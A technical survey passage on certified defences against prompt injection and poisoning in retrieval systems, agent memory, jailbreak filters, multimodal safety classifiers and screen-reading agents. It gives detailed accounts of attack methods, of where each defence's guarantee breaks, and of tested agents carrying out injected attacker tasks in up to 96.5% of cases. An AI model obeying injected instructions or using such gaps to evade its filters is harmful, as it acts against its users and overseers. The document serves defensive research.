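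The rule is useful even if the mailbox already contains forgeries. If the attacker has replaced at most k emails, the original mailbox differs from the current one by at most k emails, so a lead of more than 2k shows that the original would have produced the same answer. This holds only if the model gives the same answer whenever it reads the same document, so Xiang and colleagues have it always choose the most probable token.

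### Counting votes in free text

Votes are harder to count when the model writes its answers freely, because software may not recognise "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as the same answer. RobustRAG, a system by Xiang and colleagues, has two methods for handling this.

Keyword aggregation counts words instead of whole answers. The software discards any reply of "I don't know", extracts the keywords from the others, and counts each keyword at most once per reply. For short answers, it keeps the keywords that appear in at least min(0.2n, 3) of the n remaining replies. The model then answers the question again from these keywords, without seeing any passage. With ten remaining replies, the threshold is two, so one poisoned passage that names Mount Fuji cannot get "Fuji" onto the list unless a clean reply also contains it.

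To certify an answer against one poisoned passage, the software examines the keywords from the clean passages. At a threshold of two, a keyword survives if it appears in at least two clean replies and is dropped if it appears in none, so the attacker controls only whether keywords that appear in exactly one survive. The software tries every combination of these undecided keywords, has the model answer from each, and records the worst score. If there are more than 15 undecided keywords, it records a score of zero instead.

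Decoding aggregation combines the passages as the model writes. For each new token, the model computes a separate set of probabilities from each passage, and the software adds them up. A poisoned passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the leading token is ahead by more than a set margin, the software chooses it. Otherwise, the software uses the token the model would choose without reading any passage, and the attacker cannot affect that choice.

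Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions from each of three question sets and on 50 short biographies. Each test used ten passages from Google Search, one of which the attacker controlled. This table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, with arrows from the undefended system's result to RobustRAG's. Biography accuracy is a score out of 100 from a language model judge, and all other figures are percentages.

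| Task and rule | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Attack success rate, injected instruction | Attack success rate, false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice, voting | 79 → 78 | 69 | not tested | not tested |
| RealtimeQA, keywords | 61 → 64 | 34 | 97 → 12 | 76 → 11 |
| RealtimeQA, decoding | 61 → 61 | 31 | 97 → 5 | 76 → 3 |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 57 → 56 | 31 | 93 → 10 | 38 → 9 |
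| Natural Questions, decoding | 57 → 53 | 36 | 93 → 6 | 38 → 5 |
| Biographies, keywords | 71.8 → 62.2 | 46.4 | 98 → 0 | 44 → 0 |
| Biographies, decoding | 71.8 → 70.6 | 38.8 | 98 → 0 | 44 → 0 |

Certified accuracy is the share of questions that the system is guaranteed to answer correctly whatever the poisoned passage contains. For RealtimeQA with keywords it is 34%, but the system answered 64% correctly under the attacks tested. Its accuracy under the worst possible one-passage attack lies between those figures. The 38.8 for biographies is weaker than a proof, because there were too many possible texts to check and Xiang and colleagues scored a random sample. Their certification also needs clean passages and a known correct answer, so it can be used to test a defence but not to check individual answers in use.

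*SilentRetrieval* (2026) tested a simpler version of isolation against a different attack and found a much smaller benefit. The software grouped answers by meaning and took the largest group. The attack success rate fell from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages and to 31.4% with ten. Adding two defences to the retrieval step reduced it to 21.3% but made the system 11 times slower.

### Choosing which documents to trust

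Keywords lose much of what a long answer needs, so later systems compare the documents to select some of them, then have the model read those in the usual way. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) starts with a separate answer from each document. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the software finds the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents, because search engine developers have decades of experience keeping manipulated pages out of the top results.

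This approach produced much better long answers than RobustRAG's keyword method. With GPT-4o-mini and ten documents, its biographies scored 80.1 out of 100 without an attack, compared with 61.2 for the keyword method and 81.0 for the undefended system. When the lowest-ranked document contained an injected instruction, this approach scored 79.0, the keyword method 61.4 and the undefended system 9.8.

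Shen and colleagues offer a less direct guarantee than a vote count. They prove that if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and the contradiction checker is accurate enough, the chance of selecting a poisoned document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. The proof gives no specific figure for ten documents. The checker is also a model, so an attacker might fool it. It scored about 91% on an ordinary test and 70% on one written to be difficult.

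*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the separate answers. A small open model reads the question with each document, and the software measures how the document changes that model's internal representation. It removes the part of the change that all the documents share, finds the centre of what remains, and discards documents far from it. The main model then answers from at most half of the documents (rounded up) in a single call. Quan and colleagues prove that the filter removes every poisoned document if most documents are clean and every poisoned one is far enough from every clean one in this representation. They acknowledge that some false documents may not be far enough away. The adaptive attackers in their tests knew the method but could not query the small model. But a real attacker might guess which public model the system uses.

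### PRA-RAG

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares groups of texts instead of single ones. The system retrieves eight texts and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It represents each group as an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the texts' meaning. It then chooses the group that needs the smallest radius around it to include more than half of all the groups. Finally, it averages the embeddings of that group's three texts, giving more weight to those most similar to the question, and the model answers from the average.

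The next table gives accuracy under the PoisonedRAG attack, followed by the attack success rate, in percent. One of the eight texts was poisoned.

| Model and questions | Undefended | RobustRAG, keywords | PRA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 26 / 46 | 66 / 9 | 62 / 1 |
| Mistral-7B, MS-MARCO | 33 / 18 | 66 / 12 | 63 / 1 |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 17 / 48 | 56 / 24 | 37 / 3 |
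| Vicuna-7B, Natural Questions | 31 / 45 | 40 / 8 | 49 / 1 |
| Vicuna-7B, MS-MARCO | 35 / 33 | 40 / 7 | 68 / 1 |
| Vicuna-7B, HotpotQA | 23 / 43 | 31 / 10 | 49 / 0 |

PRA-RAG had a lower attack success rate than RobustRAG in every comparison, but with Mistral-7B it also gave fewer correct answers. It took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 26 to 27 for RobustRAG.

Its certificate is much weaker than these results suggest, because it limits how far an attack can move the selected embedding, not how much the answer can change. The limit is an angle, which averaged 1.23 radians (about 70 degrees) on Natural Questions with Mistral-7B under the PoisonedRAG attack. In one test with Vicuna-7B it was 2.34 radians (about 134 degrees), which would let an attacker turn the embedding most of the way toward the opposite direction. No theorem in the paper connects these angles to the answer's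 wording.

The certificate also applies only if most of the groups are clean, meaning they contain no poisoned text. If one of the eight texts is poisoned, 35 of the 56 groups are clean. If two are poisoned, only 20 groups are clean, so the certificate no longer applies. By comparison, replacing three documents would not change the result of a unanimous vote among eight. Tan and colleagues state that their method relies only on this majority of clean groups, but in their appendix they also assume that clean and poisoned groups are separated in the embedding space.

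Retrieving more texts makes it possible to tolerate more poisoned ones, but the number of groups to check grows quickly. With 16 texts, a question took 68 seconds. Checking a random sample of 200 groups reduced this to 11 seconds and hardly changed the measured results. However, Tan and colleagues prove only that sampling is unlikely to overestimate the limit. A security guarantee requires proof that sampling is unlikely to underestimate it, because an underestimate makes the system appear safer than it is.

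### Voting over an agent's memory

An agent that stores notes from its conversations has a similar problem, because any user can plant a false note by talking to it. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) presents a certified defence. A server signs each note when the agent saves it, and the agent later ignores unsigned notes. In Sharma's tests, this reduced the success rate of attackers who wrote directly to the database from at least 93% to zero. It does not stop a legitimate user from planting a false note through conversation, because the server signs those notes too.

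To limit what such a user can do, SMSR retrieves the 20 most relevant notes, draws five at random and has the model answer from them. It does this five times. A judge model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common label. If one of the 20 notes is false, each draw has a 5 in 20 chance of including it. In the worst case, every draw that includes it produces a malicious answer, so the attacker wins a majority with probability

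10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 10.4%.

| False notes among the 20 | Chance that a draw includes one | Limit on attack success | Retrieved notes needed for a limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 10.4% | 21 |
| 2 | 44.7% | 40.2% | 39 |
| 3 | 60.1% | 68.4% | 57 |

With one false note, 8.0% of 450 attempts succeeded against the defence. When the attacker planted the note through ordinary conversation, the defence reduced the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%. Utility fell from 90% to 85%, and each question needed ten model calls instead of one. A simpler consistency check, modelled on the existing A-MemGuard defence, offers no guarantee but did at least as well against one false note, with an attack success rate of 3.8%.

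The judge is there because clean answers to the same question vary in wording, while malicious ones tend to repeat the same false claim. Matching answers by wording can therefore let two malicious answers outvote three clean ones. On the same set of answers in 15 scenarios, choosing the most common wording let 93.3% of attacks succeed, compared with 13.3% for choosing the most common label.

The judge is also the weakest part of the guarantee. Sharma's scenarios each had a known correct answer and a known malicious one, but a company using the system would have no such list. If a judge could reliably recognise the correct answer without that list, the vote would be almost unnecessary. The proof also has a smaller gap. It assumes that an attacker needs three of the five labels, but if the labels split two malicious, two correct and one neither, the result depends on how the software breaks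 the tie.

### Where the bound breaks

A vote fails when the attacker supplies most of the documents. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were poisoned. PoisonedRAG's five passages per question could fill every place in a system that retrieves five. The budget k therefore has to reflect how many documents an attacker can get retrieved, and one stranger can easily send ten emails. A designer could give each sender one vote, but this helps only if the attacker cannot easily create new senders. Keeping poisoned documents out of the collection would help more, but it has received little attention. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 of the 64 attack papers begin by poisoning stored content, while only 4 of the 56 defence papers mainly protect or repair the store.

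Facts that appear in only one document are another problem. Suppose one email reports a delay and the other nine do not mention the schedule. If the nine count as having no answer, "late" wins by 1 to 0, but a certificate against even one forged email needs a lead of at least three. If the nine count as "on time", the true report loses. RobustRAG's keyword threshold has the same weakness. When only five replies contain an answer, the threshold falls to one, and a single poisoned passage can then add any word to the list.

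Separate answers also miss conclusions that depend on several documents. One email might give a part's delivery date as 20 May, and another might give 10 May as the date assembly must begin. A model that reads each email separately can't tell that the project is late. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer, and they suggest splitting harder ones into simpler questions. RobustRAG also allows the model to read passages in groups. Larger groups generally gave better answers without an attack but lowered certified accuracy, because there were fewer votes and one poisoned passage could spoil a whole group. SMSR has the model read five notes at a time, with a similar loss.

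Each model call has a shorter prompt, so the extra calls add less time than full-length calls would. With ten passages, RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an undefended system.

### Ranking sources by standing

A vote gives every document equal weight, but users often have good reason to trust some more than others. Shkolnikov's system controls actions with ordinary code and handles the answer's wording by ranking its sources. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's request, then retrieved documents, then web results. Before answering, the model rewrites the material from each lower-ranked source as plain statements without commands. The final prompt labels each source with its rank. It instructs the model to follow the higher-ranked source in a conflict, and to name the source of any relevant fact that appears only on a web page.

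None of this comes with a proof, since the model may ignore its instructions. Besides resistance to injected instructions, Shkolnikov's held-out test measured how the system handled facts:

| Test | Undefended | Sources ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the higher-ranked source in a conflict | 52% | 100% |
| Kept a planted false fact out of the answer | 67% | 82% |
| Named the source of a fact found only on a web page | 0% | 92% |
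| Completed an ordinary task correctly | 77% | 73% |

The result for conflicts is the strongest, although it comes from only 40 cases. The improvement on planted facts could be due to chance. The undefended model could not have named its sources, because it received all the text in one prompt with nothing to show where each part came from. The system needs one extra model call for each untrusted source, so two to four calls in total.

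Ranking can preserve a true fact that a vote would discard, because the answer can include the fact and name its source. But ranking cannot settle a disagreement between sources of the same rank, such as ten emails from outside the company. In the email example, the designer could rank the project's official schedule above all the emails and have the summary attribute any conflicting claim to its sender. The manager could then ask the sender about it.

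## Certifying a decision against changed words and pixels

Voting over documents protects an answer when an attacker controls a few whole documents. Other certificates cover an attacker who can change any part of a single input, but only slightly, for example by swapping a few words in a message or altering an image too faintly for a person to notice. Most rely on randomised smoothing, in which a classifier votes on many randomly altered copies of the input. A small change to the input barely changes the collection of copies, so it can shift the vote only by a limited amount.

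A classifier is a model that assigns its input one of a fixed set of labels. The email assistant could use one as a filter that marks each message or attached image "harmful" or "safe".

### Voting over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the best-known version, for images, in 2019. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, describe it in these steps:

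1. The software makes n copies of the image and adds random Gaussian noise to every colour value in each copy.
2. The classifier gives a verdict on each copy, and the most common verdict wins.
3. From the number of winning votes, the software computes a lower bound on the probability that the classifier gives this verdict on a noisy copy. The bound has a small chosen chance of being wrong, such as 0.1%.
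4. If the bound is at least one half, the software returns the verdict and a radius within which no change to the image can flip it. Otherwise it abstains.

Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, give the radius in a general form:

r = σ × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

- r is the largest change the certificate covers, measured by squaring the change in each colour value, adding the squares and taking the square root.
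- σ is the standard deviation of the noise.
- p is the probability that the classifier gives the verdict on a noisy copy. In practice the software uses the lower bound from step 3.
- τ is the threshold that this probability must stay above for the verdict to stand, which is 0.5 in a majority vote between two verdicts.
- Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

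The formula comes from finding the worst classifier consistent with p. The noisy copies of the original image form a cloud around it, and the noisy copies of the attacker's image form an identical cloud a distance d away. The worst classifier gives the verdict only in a region that contains a share p of the first cloud and as little as possible of the second. With Gaussian noise, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary and contains a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) of the second cloud. The radius is the distance at which that share falls to τ. No classifier with the same p can do worse, so the result holds for any model, and nobody has to inspect its internals.

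### What the radius allows

Suppose σ is 0.5, p is 0.9 and τ is 0.5, and colour values run from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, so r is about 0.64. A 224 by 224 colour image has three channels per pixel, or 150,528 values. An attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each value by 0.64 ÷ √150,528, or about 0.0017, which is less than half a step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

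Visible text needs a far larger change. Turning 333 black pixels white fully changes about 1,000 channel values, which gives a distance of about √1,000, or 32. Turning even one black pixel white gives a distance of 1.7, so text injected into an image falls well outside the certificate. Adding more noise does not solve this, because with p at 0.9, a radius of 32 needs a σ of about 25, which would leave nothing of the image to classify. Smoothing can therefore cover the faint pixel changes that mislead screen-reading agents, but not text injected into the screen.

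A radius also has to start from some original input. If a stranger writes an entire email, there is no original to measure changes from. The certificate is more useful when an attacker edits something the filter already catches, such as a known harmful request, to get it through. It can also cover an image from a trusted source that somebody may have altered slightly in transit.

### Hiding words

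Words have no values in between, so the software has to delete, mask or replace them instead of adding Gaussian noise. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, start from a method that keeps a random s of a text's n words and masks the rest. If an attacker has changed d words and the mask hides all of them, the copy is the same as it would have been without the attack. The chance that a copy shows at least one changed word is

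Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) ÷ C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. With two possible verdicts, the attacker cannot flip the vote if p − Δ is more than 0.5. The table applies this to a 20-word message, assuming that the classifier gives the right verdict on 95% of masked copies.

| Words kept | Δ for one changed word | Δ for two changed words | Most changed words the certificate covers |
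|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 19% | 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 45% | 2 |
| 10 | 50% | 76% | 0 |

Few classifiers could judge a message correctly from two of its words, so the first row is less practical than it looks. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a filter that labels prompts safe or harmful. Keeping every token certifies nothing. Keeping fewer makes it more likely that a copy excludes the attacker's changes, but it also makes the verdict less reliable.

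CluCERT tries to keep the text readable by replacing masked words with similar ones, such as synonyms, and discarding copies whose meaning differs from the main group's. It also multiplies Δ by a factor between 0 and 1 that measures how stable the meaning is, which allows a larger radius. Both steps add assumptions. The calculation of Δ works only if the replacements do not depend on the hidden words, since a synonym of an attacker's word would still carry the attacker's influence. A designer who cannot prove that the stability factor is below 1 should set it to 1.

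CluCERT also has a language model first shorten the text to its most important words, and it counts changes in the shortened version. An attacker who changes one word of the original might alter which words the model picks, and so change several words of the shortened version.

### The knapsack bound

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, find the worst possible classifier for text by solving a knapsack problem, which means choosing items to pack in a bag of limited capacity. Each possible noisy copy is an item. Its weight is the probability of drawing that copy from the original text, and its value is the probability of drawing it from the attacker's version. The software adds items in order of their ratio of value to weight, lowest first, until the total weight reaches p. The total value is then the lowest probability to which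 an attacker could reduce the verdict, so the verdict is safe if that total is at least τ.

The solution is simple when the software masks each token independently with probability β. The mask hides all d changed tokens with probability β^d, and such a copy is equally likely from either text. Every other copy of the original shows at least one token that the attacker has removed, so the attacker's text cannot produce it. These copies go into the bag first because they have no value, which gives

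p_worst ≥ p − (1 − β^d)

For instance, if β is 0.1, p is 0.999, and the attacker changes two tokens, p_worst is at least 0.009. Replacing tokens with random ones gives a bound at least as strong as masking them does for the same p and β (in the range Chen and colleagues consider), but the two bounds are nearly equal when the vocabulary is large.

Chen and colleagues applied the bound to filters that detect jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model break its safety rules. For 50 harmful requests, they calculated how many tokens an attacker could change before the filter might label the request safe. With random replacement, the average was 2.02 tokens for a filter based on GPT-4o, 1.54 for Llama-3-8B and 1.02 for Vicuna-7B.

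These figures depend on a very low threshold. The filter labels a request harmful if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies, or roughly one in 22,000, look harmful. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 10% in a smaller comparison, the average radius fell to zero. With masking, this follows from the formula, because when β is 0.1, changing one token can reduce even a p of 1 to 0.1, which does not exceed 10%. A filter with the original threshold could easily block harmless messages. Chen and colleagues chose that threshold using harmless prompts but did not measure the false alarm rate on a separate set.

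A much larger radius would make little sense for short requests, because Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that someone could change an average of only 2.12 tokens before a request might stop being harmful. The certificate does less well on long requests. When they repeated each request five times, the estimate rose to 14.60 tokens, but the certified average with Llama-3-8B reached only 6.62, even with more noise. They also prove that nobody can improve the bound using p alone, so a larger radius would require more information about how the model behaves.

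The certificate covers substituted tokens but not inserted or deleted ones, so it doesn't apply when a stranger adds a sentence to a message. Chen and colleagues partly address this by adding padding to the end of the request and treating an appended attack as a change to the padding. With Llama-3-8B, this approach covered an average of 6.41 substitutions in the part of the text that received noise.

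Testing such defences only with attacks can make them look much stronger than they are. Chen and colleagues also built an attack that adds 20 tokens to a request and adapts them to the whole defended system. Under this attack, models refused only 0 to 2% of requests with four defences that don't use random noise, but still refused 62 to 88% with three that do. Twenty added tokens can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, so they expect the true worst-case refusal rate for the noisy defences to be much lower. They think the noise made successful attacks harder to find.

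### SmoothLLM and its extra assumption

SmoothLLM makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and runs the language model on all of them. A judge labels each reply as a jailbreak or not, and SmoothLLM returns one of the replies with the majority label. The defence targets attacks that add a carefully chosen string of characters, called a suffix, to a harmful request. Such a suffix often stops working when a few of its characters are changed at random.

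*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) contains the original proof. As *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* sets out, it assumes that the suffix never works once at least k of its characters have changed. If α is the probability that the attack fails on one altered copy, the probability that it fails on at least half of N copies is

Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

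Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, each with 7 billion parameters. Attack success declined gradually as more characters changed and never quite reached zero. For one type of attack on Llama 2, they fitted the curve 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which levels off at 1.3%. They therefore replaced "never works" with "works with probability at most ε", which gives

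α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k characters of the suffix change)

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example, a 240-character prompt ends with a 100-character suffix, and SmoothLLM alters 24 characters. If ε is 0.05, the fitted curve gives k = 6. At least 6 of the 24 altered characters fall in the suffix about 97.5% of the time, so α is at least about 0.93. With ten copies, the formula then gives the defence a success rate above 99.9%, which exceeds their 95% target.

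That result is more like a forecast for known attacks than a certificate. The formula requires ε to hold for the particular suffix an attacker uses, but the fitted curve is an average over many suffixes. Some suffixes may withstand typing errors much better than average, and an adaptive attacker would look for those. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who does not adapt to the altered copies.

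The knapsack bound needs no assumption about suffixes. Chen and colleagues used it with the same kind of random character changes and certified the GPT-4o filter against an average of 3.84 changed characters. This certificate covers the filter's verdict, whereas SmoothLLM's formula concerns the model's own replies.

### Changing text and image together

A message can combine words and a picture, and an attacker can alter both. Certifying the text and the image separately is not enough, because each certificate assumes that the other part stays fixed. Suppose a filter labels 90% of a message's noisy copies harmful and needs more than 50% to call the message harmful. If changing either the text or the image could lower the figure to 60%, the decision would survive either change alone. Changing both might lower the figure to 30%, which would reverse the decision.

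Delattre and colleagues therefore use a joint budget that lets the attacker change up to d tokens and move the image by up to a distance ε. The software adds random changes to both parts at once and works out the worst classifier for the pair. It ranks each noisy pair by the probability that the attacker's version produces it divided by the probability that the original does. This ratio is the text's ratio multiplied by the image's. The worst classifier labels only the pairs below a cut-off "harmful", and the software sets the cut-off so that these pairs make up a share p of the original's noisy copies. It then calculates how often the attacker's version would produce a pair below the cut-off.

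For masked text and Gaussian image noise, the result is

p_worst = β^d × Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ε/σ), where q = (p − (1 − β^d)) ÷ β^d

This formula reduces to the ordinary image formula when no tokens change and to the masking formula when the image doesn't change. The table shows the largest image change the formula allows when σ is 0.5, β is 0.25, p is 0.95 and τ is the same low threshold of 0.0046%.

| Changed tokens | Certified image distance |
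|---|---|
| 0 | 2.78 |
| 1 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 1.17 |
| 3 | No certificate |

Separate certificates would cover either two changed tokens or an image distance of up to 2.78. The joint certificate does not cover an attacker who changes two tokens and also shifts the image by 2.78, because once two tokens have changed, it covers an image distance of only up to 1.17.

Delattre and colleagues tested the method on memes that are harmful only when the picture and caption are combined. They started with the Hateful Memes collection and a safety model called LLaVA-Guard. They removed captions that the model labelled unsafe on their own, erased the writing from the pictures, and checked that the pictures were safe too. This left 400 pairs that the model labelled unsafe only when given both parts. One caption reads "Look how many people love you", and changing "love" to "hate" can change the label.

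The paper's main results come from about 100 of these pairs, chosen because at least one method could certify them, so the rates would be lower on the full set. Here the attacker adds tokens to the end of the caption, and the experiment replaces tokens at random instead of masking them.

| Method | Average image distance | Average added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
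| Joint | 3.76, with one added token | 3.07 |

With σ at 0.5, the joint certificate covered 38% of the pairs against three added tokens and an image distance of 0.5. It covered almost none against five or more added tokens. When the attacker could change any word of the caption, the joint certificate covered an average of only 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for text alone. In an accuracy test, the filter caught only 34% of the unsafe memes when noise was applied to the whole caption, compared with 94% when the noise affected only the added part.

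Delattre and colleagues tested the certificates with an adaptive attack on 20 examples, alternately adjusting the added text and the image to make noisy copies look safe. The attack raised the "safe" figure to about 74% at the certified budgets and to about 90% with four more tokens. Breaking a certificate would require more than 99.995%. The attack revealed no error in the certificates, but the wide gap between its results and 99.995% comes mostly from the low threshold.

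### From a verdict to a written answer

As with votes over documents, software cannot count free-text answers by their exact words. Seferis and colleagues therefore have a second model, called an oracle, sort the answers into a few classes. It can label them harmful or harmless, match them to a robot's fixed list of commands, or group them by meaning. The software adds noise to the image but leaves the text prompt unchanged, then counts the votes for each class.

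The oracle may make mistakes. If it mislabels a share e of answers in both directions, and q is the share of votes for a class, the true share is

p = (q − e) ÷ (1 − 2e)

If q is above 0.5 and e is below 0.5, p is at least q, so Seferis and colleagues conclude that the software can safely use q even when e is unknown. This conclusion assumes that the oracle errs equally often in both directions. Suppose it passes 20% of harmful answers as harmless but never does the reverse. A measured 90% of harmless answers would then mean a true share of only 87.5%. The certificate would still hold for the oracle's verdict, but it would slightly overstate how safe the answers are.

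Seferis and colleagues tested the harmful-or-harmless version on LLaVA 1.6, a model that reads images and text, with Gemma 2 as the oracle. They used harmful requests from an earlier study in which altered images had made models comply. For most requests, the software could certify that a majority of answers would remain refusals under small changes to the image. It could not certify this for one of the four requests they plotted, because the model mostly gave harmful answers even without an attack. The certificate also does not cover the wording of an answer, so an attacker could still change how the model describes the image, as long as the oracle classified the description as harmless.

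Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify an earlier stage instead. The image encoder is the part of the model that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Xia and colleagues average the features over noisy copies and prove a limit on how far an attacker can turn them away from the original features:

cosine similarity ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. S measures how well the encoder resists noise, on a scale from 0 to 1. If S is 0.95, σ is 0.5 and ε is 0.25, the similarity is at least 0.75. This bound can help certify the label chosen by a system that picks the closest label to an image. If the model writes an answer instead, the bound has the same weakness as PRA-RAG's limit on document embeddings, because no theorem connects the features to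 the words the model writes.

The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that certificates suit individual components that process images, but that certifying how a model combines its inputs, writes text and follows instructions remains difficult.

### The cost in model calls

Smoothing needs many copies because p can only be estimated. Suppose every copy receives the same verdict and the designer accepts a 0.1% chance that the bound is wrong. With 100 copies, the designer can conclude only that p is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75 when σ and τ are both 0.5. With 10,000 copies, the radius rises to 1.60. Seferis and colleagues similarly found that with LLaVA, 100 copies gave about half the radius that 10,000 did.

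| Test | Model calls per input | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM example | 10, plus the judge | Not given |
| LLaVA 1.6, image noise | 100 | 2.8 seconds on four A100 processors |
| LLaVA 1.6, image noise | 1,000 | 38 seconds on four A100 processors |
| LLaVA-Guard, image noise | 10,000 | 156 seconds on one H100 processor |
| LLaVA-Guard, joint certificate | 10,000 per estimate | About 500 seconds on one H100 processor |
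| Text filters with the knapsack bound | 1,000,000 | Not given |

Delattre and colleagues cut the time needed to compute the joint certificate to about 44 seconds by calculating it in a single pass, but this reduced the average image distance from 2.07 to 1.55. Both versions are too slow for a filter that must check every message before an assistant reads it, though a company could use the slower one to test a filter before release.

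Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of the calls with a quick check, such as whether the model is confident enough about a single noisy copy. They set the required confidence using a sample of ordinary inputs. On an image classifier, standard smoothing used 2,000 calls per image and certified 70% of images at a radius of 0.14. The quick check certified 56% with 51 calls, including 50 to choose the verdict. When images that failed the quick check also went through the full procedure, 72% were certified, with an average of 829 calls.

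The check that needs less computation guarantees only that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will pass it even though an attacker has flipped their verdict. It no longer protects each input individually. The 5% limit also holds only if the unaltered inputs resemble the sample used to set the check. A filter for incoming email could not rely on that limit, because a stranger who writes a whole message can write one unlike the sample.

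## Agents that read screens

Pixel certificates cover only faint changes to an image, but anyone who sends an email or buys an advertisement can put whole sentences on a user's screen. Computer-use agents read those sentences because they operate ordinary programs much as a person does. The application running the agent takes a screenshot, the model chooses where to click or what to type, and the application performs that action and takes another screenshot.

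An email assistant's planner can write "search, summarise, send" without reading any email, because each tool's function is known in advance. But the planner for an agent that works through a screen needs to see the screen to determine whether a browser is open, where the search box is, or whether a pop-up covers the page. A screenshot mixes a site's own buttons with text from strangers, so the planner also reads every advert and review in view.

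Policies are also harder to write for these agents. A request to send an email includes a recipient, which ordinary code can check against the company directory, while a click is only two coordinates. Foerster and colleagues point out that the same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is at that point on the screen.

The screen can also change before the agent acts. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured an average gap of 6.5 seconds between looking and acting on tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark for computer-use agents. An attacker can use that gap to change what the agent is about to click.

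### Injections that agents see

Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *VPI-Bench*, built working copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messenger and an email client. They put visible instructions in pop-ups, chat messages and emails, where a stranger could put them. In 306 test cases, they tested whether these instructions could make agents change files, run commands, send messages or leak private data.

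Claude Sonnet 3.7, with full control of a computer, carried out the attacker's task in 17% of the BBC cases and 46% of the messenger cases. GPT-5, in a browser agent without extra defences, did so in 50% of the email cases and 96.5% of the Amazon and BBC cases. Adding a warning to the system prompt made no significant difference. The user's request had a much larger effect. On the email client, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 97% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in 17% when the user asked for a summary.

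Newer models resist much better, though screens have remained a weak point. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts at an attack in a coding environment. When the model operated a screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it still reached 57.1%. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on the later Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. That is a large improvement, but a measured rate doesn't guarantee that every attack will fail.

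### CaMeL-NOVA

Foerster and colleagues' CaMeL-NOVA adapts CaMeL's version of the dual-model pattern to screens and keeps its control-flow integrity. The planner writes the whole program before the agent takes its first screenshot, with a branch for each expected situation. This is feasible because only a few of the many possible screens matter at any step. For example, a step may depend only on whether the browser is open or whether the page has a pop-up.

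Each part of the plan follows the same pattern:

1. **Observe.** A quarantined vision model describes the screenshot, or software lists the elements of the web page.
2. **Verify.** A quarantined language model compares this observation with a statement that the planner wrote in advance, and answers "OK", "FAIL" or "UNKNOWN".
3. **Act.** The interpreter follows the branch for that answer and performs the action that the planner wrote there.

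Cookie banners are a good example, because a planner cannot predict whether a site will show one. Foerster and colleagues publish a plan for a user who wants to browse a database of natural products. The program lists the page's elements and checks whether a cookie pop-up with consent buttons is visible. If the answer is "OK", it works through four descriptions of the consent button, such as a button that accepts all cookies. For each, the vision model looks for a match in the screenshot, and if it finds none, another search goes through the page's elements. When either search returns coordinates, the interpreter clicks there and checks whether the screen has changed. If there is no banner, the program moves on to the user's task.

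The planner receives none of the descriptions, answers or coordinates. Its standing instructions cover routine matters such as cookie banners, so it does not have to work out how to handle them for each task.

Plans for screens are much longer than plans for agents with ordinary tools. The table gives averages per plan.

| | CaMeL on AgentDojo | CaMeL on screens, basic instructions | CaMeL-NOVA on screens |
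|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 72 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
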